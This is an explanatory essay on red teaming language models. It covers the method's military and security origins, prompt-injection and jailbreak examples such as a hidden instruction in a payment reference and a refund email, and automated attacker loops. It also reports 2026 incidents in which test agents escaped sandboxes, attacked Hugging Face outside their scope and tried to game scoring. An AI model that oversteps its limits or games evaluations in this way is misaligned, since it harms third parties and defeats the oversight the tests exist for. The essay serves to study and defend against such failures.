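# Red teaming of language models as a meeting of security research, psychology and machine-learning safety

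## What is red teaming, and how did it come to be done to language models?

Red teaming is the authorised testing of a system by people or programs who act as its adversary. The system may be a battle plan, a company's computer network or, since about 2022, a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. The people who do the testing are called red teamers, whether they are employees, short-term contractors or volunteers, and the language model they attack is called the target model. They want to find out how it fails, preferably before someone malicious does. Armed forces and computer-security specialists had practised red teaming for decades before anyone tried it on a language model. It has since taken in ideas from social psychology and machine-learning research.

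### Language models and their safeguards

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To answer a question, the program predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. It usually picks among the likely pieces partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, which makes the model harder to test.

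After this first stage, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further by collecting examples or ratings of good and bad answers and adjusting the model to make good answers more probable. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches a model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Because it shifts probabilities rather than adding a fixed rule, a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. Safety training is one of several safeguards, which are measures against harmful output or action. Others include filters that check text going into or out of the model and limits on the files and accounts it can reach.

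A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a library runs a chatbot trained never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. If a reader claims to be a novel's editor, checking the last chapter for errors, and the chatbot then names the murderer, the reader's message is a jailbreak.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Suppose the library's chatbot can also summarise web pages, and a publisher has hidden a line in its page telling any chatbot to recommend the publisher's new thriller. A reader who asks for a summary gets an advertisement. The model receives the reader's request and the publisher's page as one run of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which part it should follow.

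### War games and official doubters

Accounts of where the "red" comes from differ. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military with the term and say red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in the Cold War. They also cite an older precedent from the writer Micah Zenko, the Devil's Advocate whom the Catholic church appointed in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

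Playing the enemy in a war game is a different job from arguing against a candidate for sainthood. Armies came to value the second job, arguing against an accepted view, after their own analysts had agreed with one another and been wrong. Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions after its analysts failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The US Department of Defense formed red team units after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a military school at Fort Leavenworth began to teach officers how to question a plan. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) cites the official inquiry into the Iraq War, which found that ministers' case rested on intelligence stated with unjustified certainty. The ministry argues that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis.

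The ministry distinguishes a "red cell", which adopts the viewpoint of an adversary, from a "red team", which challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions. People often confuse the two. By these definitions, much of what AI companies call red teaming is the work of a red cell.

### Tiger teams

Computer security became a separate concern in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one machine at once from separate terminals. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the first clear statement of the problem to a 1967 conference, where Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency said that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". The RAND Corporation, a research institute, was already running trial break-ins for the government. In 1972 an Air Force panel reported that "tiger teams", groups of experts assigned to get past a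 system's controls, had succeeded every time they tried.

Karger and Schell (1974) described the best-documented of these early tests in *Multics Security Evaluation*. Multics was a time-sharing system designed from the start with security in mind, and the Air Force wanted to know whether users with different security clearances could safely share it. Karger and Schell (2002) recalled in *Thirty Years Later* that the manufacturer, Honeywell, had turned down a proposal to improve the system's security because it considered the system secure enough already. The Air Force also ran the test to get evidence that it was not.

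Karger and Schell looked for weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They found a way through in each and did not look for a second. They estimated that the exercise took at most 257 working hours and $1,560 of computer time, and required the skills of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of programming Multics. They rehearsed on a machine at another site because a crash on the main target, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would have given them away. They still crashed the main target twice through typing errors. They also planted a hidden entrance in the software, which Honeywell then unknowingly delivered to the Pentagon. Nobody noticed the entrance until about a year after the report came out, although the report contained a hint.

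The verdict was that Multics was much better than its contemporaries, and that the Air Force could use it, with some improvements, as long as every user held at least a Secret clearance. It was unfit for open use, where some users might be malicious. A security engineer today would say that the verdict depended on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what access and skill they have, and what they could damage.

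Karger and Schell also made clear that a tiger team can show that a system has weaknesses but can never prove that it has none. They did not think patches would solve the problem, and wanted a redesign around a core small enough to be proved correct mathematically. The limit they described applies to every form of red teaming since, because a team that finds nothing may just have been unlucky.

On this evidence, tiger teams began about twenty years before the 1990s, where Majumdar and colleagues place them. Breaking into computers with permission became a profession in the 1990s, and *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes the hackers who made it one. Some worked openly with companies, some stayed underground, and a group in between published flaws on mailing lists to force companies to fix them. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of one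 hacker collective to testify as experts.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system within an agreed scope. The rules of engagement are the written limits on what the testers may do, to which systems and for how long. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before publishing it. After 2001, teams also began trying doors and phoning receptionists, as well as testing software. Security people call the deception of staff social engineering, and through it persuasion became part of security testing.

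### From altered pictures to chatbots

Machine-learning researchers came to study adversaries in a different way, through attacks on image classifiers that they published from 2013. An image classifier gives every possible label for a picture a score and picks the highest. Someone who can inspect the numbers inside the classifier can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker will raise the score of a wrong label. Each change is too small to see, but changing many thousands of pixels makes the classifier pick the wrong label. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, recall a demonstration in which a classifier could be made to label any picture an ostrich, with changes that people could not detect. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

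These attacks showed researchers that a program can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs chosen by an opponent. Unlike attacking a chatbot, altering pixels took a high level of technical skill, so few people did it. The results were also easier to judge. People rarely disagree about whether a program has mislabeled a picture, for example by calling a school bus an ostrich, but they often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

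Companies had AI red teams before ChatGPT. In October 2020 Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE, with eleven other organisations, released a public catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, and some AI laboratories published research on red teaming language models during 2022. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone who could write a sentence could attack the model. Inie and colleagues, who interviewed 28 of the early enthusiasts that winter, describe many screenshots on Twitter and Reddit and public reports of failures within hours of each new release. The word "jailbreak" was already familiar from people who had removed the manufacturer's restrictions from their phones. Developers had too few red teamers of their own, so they learned from the collections of attacks that these amateurs had posted.

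Institutions soon took up red teaming. Over 2,000 volunteers attacked language models at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, and in October President Biden signed an executive order, since rescinded, that required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-teaming results with the government. The European Union's AI Act, which the Council adopted in May 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose what adversarial testing they do.

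### Three definitions

The UK Ministry of Defence defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking to help someone reach a better-informed decision or make a more robust product. This wording was still in use in April 2026, when Wired-Gov carried a notice titled *Red Teaming Handbook* that repeated it. The definition includes no enemy or attack. Success depends on the quality of the decision, so a review may be worthwhile even if it changes nobody's plan. The definition does not help someone who needs to know whether a particular system would withstand a particular opponent.

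In security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes red team exercises in its catalogue of controls for information systems. The exercises should "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems", as quoted by Majumdar and colleagues, and reflect real-world conditions. This definition includes the adversary and the system that the British one lacks, but it leaves out harm that happens without a break-in. In 2024, for example, Air Canada was held liable for a wrong answer that its support chatbot had given a customer, although nobody had compromised the system. Gillespie and colleagues mention the case as a reason why businesses want dependable chatbots. A practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues said of the difficulty that "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

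NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing to uncover the weaknesses of an AI system, usually under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. This is broad enough to cover the Air Canada chatbot, but also nearly any organised test, because it again leaves out the adversary. The 2023 executive order contains the same sentence and a second one, absent from the glossary, about dedicated teams that use adversarial methods to look for discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The glossary entry sets no standard for what counts as a flaw and does not require independence, which the British ministry puts first.

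US agencies also define red teaming differently. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, calls it a third-party evaluation of safety and security in *AI Red Teaming*, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's description of it as done in collaboration with developers. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the term is vaguer in AI than in other fields. One cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people in his field get "really salty" when others present tests of fairness or ethics as red teaming.

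### Three questions about one chatbot

People disagree about the term "red teaming" partly because those trained in different disciplines start from different questions. In an invented example, a bank gives its customers a chatbot that can explain products, list a customer's recent payments and freeze a lost card. The chatbot must not give personal investment advice and must never reveal one customer's data to another.

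A security engineer asks how an adversary could cause damage. Her threat model is a fraudster with an ordinary account, moderate skill and plenty of time, who wants other people's data. She then looks for every way the fraudster's words could reach the chatbot, and notices that anyone who sends a payment can write a short reference line. Her rules of engagement allow two weeks and test accounts only. She sends a small payment from one test account to another, with an instruction in the reference line. From the second account, she asks the chatbot to list recent payments and watches whether it obeys the instruction. If it does so even once, with a consequence that matters, she has a finding. She may recommend removing the model's access to whatever the instruction could reach, rather than changing the model.

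A social psychologist studies how the way a request is made changes a chatbot's answer. He picks one forbidden request, such as asking for advice on moving savings into a certain fund, and writes several versions that differ in only one respect. One version is plain, in another the customer claims to be a branch manager, and in a third the customer first gets the chatbot to agree to several small, harmless things. He takes these variations from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, which describe when people tend to comply: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. (The UK Ministry of Defence lists six of them, under slightly different names, as pressures that can influence the thinking of its own staff.) He runs each version a few hundred times because the answers vary, so a single piece of forbidden advice is little evidence.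 His finding is a difference in how often the chatbot gives the advice between the plain version and another one.

A machine-learning safety researcher wants to know how often the model misbehaves and how training can change that. She needs far more requests than a person would want to write, so she uses automated red teaming, in which a program, usually another language model, writes and refines the attacks. She collects 2,000 attempts to obtain investment advice. A judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, counts 100 successes, an attack success rate of 5%. She trains the model further on its failures and tries 2,000 new attempts, of which 24 succeed, a rate of 1.2%. She also checks that the chatbot has not started refusing honest questions about interest rates.

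All three have tested the same chatbot competently, but each could miss what the others found. Suppose that after the extra training the chatbot gives forbidden advice in response to 1% of plain requests and 12% of requests from someone claiming to be a branch manager. If such claims make up one in fifty of the researcher's attempts, they raise her overall rate only from 1% to about 1.2%, which almost hides the twelvefold effect. Her figure doesn't reflect the flaw in the reference line, because all her attempts came through the chat window. The security engineer may well leave the investment advice out of her report, because nobody broke in to get it.

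## What does it take from security engineering, and should the model or the whole system be tested?

The security engineer who hid an instruction in a payment reference was following a routine that her profession developed on ordinary software over several decades. Security engineers call one run through this routine an engagement, and the steps are much the same for a payroll database as for a chatbot.

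### The steps of an engagement

An engagement starts with the threat model, because nobody has time to test against every possible attacker. Ciaran Martin, who set up the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that official guidance once told small businesses to build defences that could stop a hostile state, which they could never have afforded. He wants organisations to rank the harms they face, such as losing access to systems, losing data or having money stolen, and to accept that they can't defend everything.

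*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three other things that belong in a threat model: the tools and resources an attack needs, the vulnerabilities in scope, and the range of attackers, from novices to well-resourced groups that can sustain a long intrusion. Analysts usually start with the worst outcomes and look to past disasters for ideas.

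The red team and its host, the organisation that owns the system, then agree on the rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules as binding both sides. The host sets the scope, promises reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and lets them publish after a grace period. The red team stays within the agreed limits and puts the host's goals first.

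Microsoft's AI red team followed the next few steps when it tested an application that used generative AI to process videos. For reconnaissance, the team scanned the services the application relied on and found an outdated copy of a common video-processing component. For the attack, the team made a video file that, when opened, caused the server to send requests to the company's internal systems. The replies revealed details that an attacker could have used to gain more privileges.

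A red team next rates the severity of each flaw it has found, based on how much damage an attacker could do and how likely one is to try. Ordinary software flaws are usually easy to rate because testers can reproduce and explain them. In its report, the red team demonstrates each flaw and argues for how seriously the host should take it.

The product's developers normally fix what the red team finds. In the same Microsoft Research podcast, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the Microsoft team's operations, compares the team to an indicator light and the developers to the mechanic. In the video case, the developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. A careful team then retests, because a repair can fail or introduce a new vulnerability. Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming is just a performance if nobody tracks the findings, acts on them and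 checks the repairs.

The flaw in the video application had nothing to do with AI, and a team that tested only the model would have missed it.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both models on their own and applications built around a model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scheme the team uses to describe its findings.

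The system is the whole model or application under test. The actor is the person the red team imitates. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and techniques are the means used at each stage, such as scanning a network or attempting a jailbreak. Where possible, the team matches both to two public MITRE catalogues, one for attacks on computers in general and one for attacks on AI. The procedure is the list of steps needed to repeat the attack. The weakness is whatever in the system made the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows. A diagram of the scheme also includes mitigations, and a single weakness may need several of them.

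Suppose an online furniture shop gives its customer-service staff an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads customers' emails, drafts replies and can issue refunds. Its instructions allow refunds only for damaged goods, and require a manager's approval for any refund above £100. A red team attacks it twice, first as a stranger who emails the shop and then as a member of staff.

| Part of the scheme | Outside sender | The assistant's own user |
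|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant, the inbox and the refund software | The same |
| Actor | A fraudster with nothing but an email address | An employee who wants money for a friend |
| Tactic | Get instructions in front of the model | Get the model to exceed its limit |
| Technique | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
| Procedure | Email a complaint that also contains an instruction to refund a stranger's order to the fraudster's bank account | Tell the assistant, falsely, that a manager has approved a refund of £400 |
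| Weakness | The model can't reliably tell a customer's text from the shop's instructions, and the refund software pays any account | The £100 limit exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions |
| Impact | Theft that anyone with an email address can repeat | Theft, with a record that blames the assistant |
| Mitigation | Refund software that pays only the card used for the order | Refund software that enforces the limit and asks the manager directly |

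Both attacks use the same assistant to take money, but a defence against one may do nothing against the other. A filter on incoming email wouldn't hinder the employee, who types into the chat window. More safety training might help somewhat against both. The two mitigations in the table would help more, and neither changes the model.

The actor in this scheme doesn't have to mean harm. If an honest customer gets no reply, writes again and receives two refunds, the shop has still lost money. The red team can record her as the actor and the double payment as the impact.

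### Eight lessons

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from these operations.

1. Start from the damage a product could do and work back to the ways of causing it. The damage depends on what the model can do and where people use it. The same model is a bigger risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with short stories. Testers can also skip attacks that a small model is too limited to fall for.
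2. Try simple attacks first. Methods that calculate an attack from the numbers inside a model, as with the altered pictures of the 2010s, need a lot of computing and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Attacks written by hand often work just as well.
3. Don't confuse red teaming with benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, which makes it easy to compare models, but it covers only harms that someone has already thought of.
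4. Use automation to cover more ground. The team built a free tool, PyRIT, that generates variations of an attack, sends them and scores the replies.
5. Keep people involved. The team has needed specialists to judge answers in fields such as medicine, people who know other languages and cultures, and testers who can imagine how someone in distress would take a reply.
6. Expect harmful content to be common and hard to measure.
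7. Look for old security problems as well as new ones. If a model reads text from strangers, designers should assume that it may produce any output at all, including any private information in its input.
8. Don't expect to finish. The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

The lessons are a team's account of its own work, and Microsoft sells many of the products involved. The paper describes five case studies but doesn't report how often each attack worked. The second lesson has some outside support. A study of 100 phishing websites that had slipped past a machine-learning filter found that the criminals had mostly used simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a logo.

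### Where a model differs from software

Microsoft could fix the video application by replacing one component, but no single line of code makes the furniture shop's assistant mistake a customer's email for an instruction from the shop. Further training on the failed cases only makes the mistake less likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough input will draw it out. On this view, training makes jailbreaks harder to find but can't rule them out.

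Sinha and colleagues accept that many flaws in AI have no known repair. They point out that researchers have studied altered pictures for over a decade and made little progress in defending against them. But security engineers already deal with a few flaws like this. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general repair. The protocol networks use to route internet traffic to one another is insecure, and too much depends on it for anyone to replace it. Engineers respond by blocking the attacks they know about, putting several layers of defence around the weak part and trying to make attacks harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues would treat a flaw like the assistant's in the same way, with one entry for the class of weakness and separate entries for each working attack.

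I find this persuasive as far as repairs go.

 The comparison is weaker for testing, because a processor flaw behaves the same way each time, and a language model may not.

Suppose the fraudster's email works on the shop's assistant in 3 runs out of 100. A tester who sends it 20 times has about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of seeing no success and ruling it out. A fraudster who sends it 100 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one refund. Retesting after a repair is harder for the same reason. Even if the repair did nothing, the email would still fail in all 100 runs about one time in twenty.

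Some harms can also occur without an attacker. In another of Microsoft's case studies, the team tested a text-to-image generator. They wrote descriptions of people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They ran each description 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. If all 50 pictures showed a male boss and a female secretary, that pattern could reinforce a stereotype, even though a single such picture isn't a fault.

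A security engineer would struggle to rate such a finding, because someone first has to decide what the right mix would be, and could reasonably choose an even split or the actual proportions in offices. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker has worked to get it. They also complain that most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

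### The model or the whole system?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming, which has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and network-connected household devices. Their evidence includes a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But no AI paper reported preparing an engagement with a host, scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software.

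These figures describe publications, which may not reflect practice. A researcher who publishes a new jailbreak may have no host to agree rules with, and a company's red team may never publish its routine work. Microsoft's team, for example, scans services and exploits ordinary software. The review shows that the two research communities work separately, but not that a merged team would find more. Sinha and colleagues don't report a trial of such a team.

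Their argument about attackers doesn't depend on the review. A criminal takes the easiest way in, whether that is through a model or a weak password. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination, and engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts if they put the right controls around them, such as the furniture shop's refund checks.

Others argue that AI and software are different in kind. Some of them want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them, and fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that the attacker faces one system, whatever its parts are made of. This is a good answer when there is an attacker, but it doesn't help much with the biased pictures, and Sinha and colleagues advise cyber teams to consult psychologists or sociologists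 about such harms.

Majumdar and colleagues also object to testing models alone, but their definition of the system includes the people who commission it, use it and eventually shut it down. They want red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The furniture shop makes many of the important decisions before there is a finished assistant to attack, so at inception its red team would ask whether a language model should handle refunds at all. During maintenance they would ask whether anyone would notice a gradual rise in refunds, and at retirement they would look for customers' emails left in old backups.

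The two papers also disagree about what red teaming is for. Sinha and colleagues call imitating adversaries its defining feature, while Majumdar and colleagues see it as a collaborative exercise in questioning assumptions, which is closer to the British military's definition. Majumdar and colleagues have less evidence for their proposal, and describe no project in which reviewing all seven stages caught something that testing the finished product would have missed. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI, because it behaves probabilistically and depends so much on the people around it. A red team involved at every stage might also be hard to distinguish from ordinary risk management.

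It also makes sense to test the model by itself, because many products may run on one model and its developer can't inspect them all. If the model tends to obey instructions hidden in documents, every product that gives it documents from strangers inherits the weakness. Microsoft put its small Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and further training, so that products built on them would start from a safer model. The team later tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals learned from training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages.

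Most of a model's products also don't exist yet when its developer has to decide whether to release it. The decision matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix the copies afterwards. Testers sometimes want to know what a model could do without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests without the filters that its released products have, in order to measure the underlying model.

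But a test of the model can't show what happens around it. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention researchers who worked out the content of encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the pieces the service sent. The model had no flaw, and only a change in how the service transmitted replies could solve the problem. In one of its own operations, the Microsoft team used prompt injection to learn about an application's internal functions, got the application to write a program that used them, and ran the program to extract private data. Each step depended on what the application had connected to the model.

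Results from a bare model therefore support claims about what the model can do and how it tends to behave, but they can't establish whether a product is safe. The furniture shop could safely use a gullible model behind strict refund checks, and a hospital could leak patients' records through a very cautious one. The evidence favours adding tests of whole systems but gives no reason to stop testing models, and neither Sinha and colleagues nor Majumdar and colleagues propose stopping.

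It is also becoming harder to test a model alone. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to give it a computer, tools and a target. The model is then part of a system, even if that system is never sold. In 2026, several of these test systems turned out to be insecure.

### Tests that reached real computers

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models, with their usual refusals reduced, could exploit software flaws. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

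OpenAI gave outside investigators access for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, separate running copies of the models, exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 later joined the attack, and the investigators quote agents that recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. The figures are approximate because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the work to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

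The test itself was part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI first reported that the models had been looking for the solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

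OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, models had broken into real systems belonging to a total of three organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the environment was connected to the internet, so the models had not escaped from anything. Their instructions said that there was no connection and set no limits on where to search. In one test, the invented target shared its name with a real website. The oldest of the three models involved identified this target as real and continued. In a different test, the newest model stopped after identifying its target as real, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

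In August OpenAI reported further incidents at outside testers. One was at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately turned on internet access so the models could work more like real attackers.

Rules of engagement were written for human penetration testers, who know which companies are outside the exercise and could lose their jobs or face prosecution for breaking into them. A model can work out the scope only from its instructions and surroundings. The rules now have to cover the behavior of the system under test as well as that of the testers.

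Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules of this kind for anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Every prompt should name the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It should state the boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, because a false description had given the models a reason to treat real computers as part of the simulation. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

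Some of OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face after recognising that it was out of scope, so written limits and isolation aren't enough. Anthropic therefore asks for several layers of protection. Before every evaluation, testers should check that the sandbox is sealed and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. During the test, an automatic monitor should alert a person and end any run that leaves the agreed scope. Anthropic published these rules only weeks after the incidents, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rules work.

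The threat model has to change too, because the target may become the attacker. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues compared this to the threat from a disloyal employee, but judged that misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions, posed very little risk at the time. The events of the following summer make that judgement look out of date.

Stricter isolation makes a test less realistic because a model without internet access can't look up tools or information as a real attacker would. This is why the AI Security Institute had allowed internet access. Anthropic still allows such tests, but wants to work out with the testers beforehand whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its scope.

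## What does it take from machine-learning safety, and can the search for failures be automated?

A penetration tester can stop after finding one way into a system, but a machine-learning researcher wants thousands of failures, so that she can train the model on some and use others to test whether the training worked. Researchers had long worked this way with image classifiers, altering pictures to fool a classifier, retraining it on those pictures, and then trying to fool it again. A computer could easily produce altered pictures, but nobody had an equally easy way to get large numbers of sentences that made a chatbot misbehave. In 2022 DeepMind and Anthropic each published a way to collect them. DeepMind had a language model write the attacks, and Anthropic paid people to write them.

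### Half a million questions

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Tay as an example of what people miss when they write every test by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, they tried to have a language model write the tests instead.

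Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Gopher also wrote the attacks. The researchers gave it the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, let it continue the list, and repeated this until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a smaller model flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive.

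Only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in an earlier collection written by paid human attackers. The program therefore did more to test how the chatbot treats a user who means no harm. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive answer, 37 did not occur in the human collection.

The researchers could look for other faults by changing the heading of the list. When Gopher wrote 100,000 questions about phone numbers, the chatbot gave a number in 3,206 of its answers, sometimes offering a real helpline in the wrong context. In another test, Gopher listed groups of people, so the researchers didn't have to guess beforehand whom the chatbot would insult. The chatbot was ruder about white men than about Sufi Muslims, which the researchers attributed to its instructions. The list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, and Perez and colleagues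 recommend that a person review such results.

They then tried reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever has scored highly. The least restrained version of the attacker drew an offensive answer more than 40% of the time, but it kept returning to one topic that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

### Almost 39,000 conversations

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker chatted with an assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the assistant offered two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances per turn to see a failure and gave Anthropic labelled pairs of answers, a convenient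 form of training data. Afterwards the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks.

The workers didn't know which of twelve models they were talking to. There were three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model;
- the same model with a long introductory text that showed it how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves;
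- a version that drafted sixteen answers and offered the two that a scoring model rated least harmful;
- a version trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that the scoring model rated highly.

Anthropic had trained the scoring model on the workers' own choices between answers.

The best-known result is that the version trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as its size increased, while the other three showed no trend with size. That trend appears only in the scoring model's ratings. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any version. The reinforcement-learning version had also been trained to get high ratings from the same scoring model, so those ratings are weak evidence that it had become safer. The version that chose among sixteen drafts was the hardest to attack overall, though often because it was evasive.

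Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that the workers had missed some kinds of attack. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write computer code, though the models had been trained on a good deal of it. Anthropic's staff, testing the models informally, found that role-play could draw out harmful answers, a type of attack missing from the published collection.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, because their targets were research chatbots without tools and later attack programs learn from each reply in ways that theirs did not. *HarmBench* (2024) compared attack methods under common conditions by running 18 of them, from 12 papers, against 33 models. Success rates were similar for large and small models of the same family but differed widely between families. A model's training therefore seems to matter much more than its size, and the 2022 result is no guarantee that larger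 models will be safer.

### The loop

Gopher's half a million questions came out in one batch, and it learned nothing from the answers while it wrote them. Most automated red teaming today adds feedback. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, describe a typical arrangement with an attacker, a target and a judge. All three can be copies of the same language model, as they were in this experiment. In outline, the procedure is:

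```
choose a goal and a budget
start an empty record

repeat until the budget runs out:
    attacker proposes a message, using the goal and the record
    target answers the message
    judge scores the answer against the goal
    add message, answer and score to the record
    adjust the attacker towards messages that score well

give the highest-scoring cases to a person to check
```

The adjustment can change the attacker's written instructions or, with reinforcement learning, its parameters. A target's answers to the same attack vary, so one lucky success can misdirect the search. Freenor and colleagues therefore sent each of their 384 attacks 50 times and scored it by the share of attempts that succeeded.

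The attacker learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including attacks the judge wrongly counts as successful. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that attackers trained on a single goal, with an off-the-shelf detector as judge, produced simpler attacks and were more often rewarded without achieving the goal.

### Why the attacker repeats itself

The attacker that kept asking about invisibility was doing what its training rewarded. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses *y* for a message the attacker writes and *R(y)* for that message's expected score. The usual training maximises the average of *R(y)* over everything the attacker writes. If one message scores higher than all the others, the attacker gets the highest average by always sending that message, and any variety lowers the average.

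Suppose three kinds of message get forbidden investment advice out of the bank's chatbot, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10%. An attacker that sends only the most successful kind succeeds 50% of the time, but the bank learns about only one flaw, however many examples it receives. After the bank fixes that flaw, the kind with a 40% success rate still works. *Stable-GFlowNet* instead trains the attacker to send each message in proportion to its score, which in this example is its success rate. The attacker would then send the three kinds 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. Its average success rate would fall to 42% (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1), but the bank would learn about all three flaws.

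Human red teamers also write near-identical attacks when they are paid by volume. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers for each set of five conversations, and some wrote one template and changed a word or two each time.

Another remedy is to reward the attacker for originality. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several methods of this kind. One adds a novelty bonus to the score, so that the hundredth variant of a successful attack scores lower than a new idea that works less often. Another, Rainbow Teaming, searches for good attacks of many kinds at once, so a strong attack of one kind doesn't displace attacks of other kinds.

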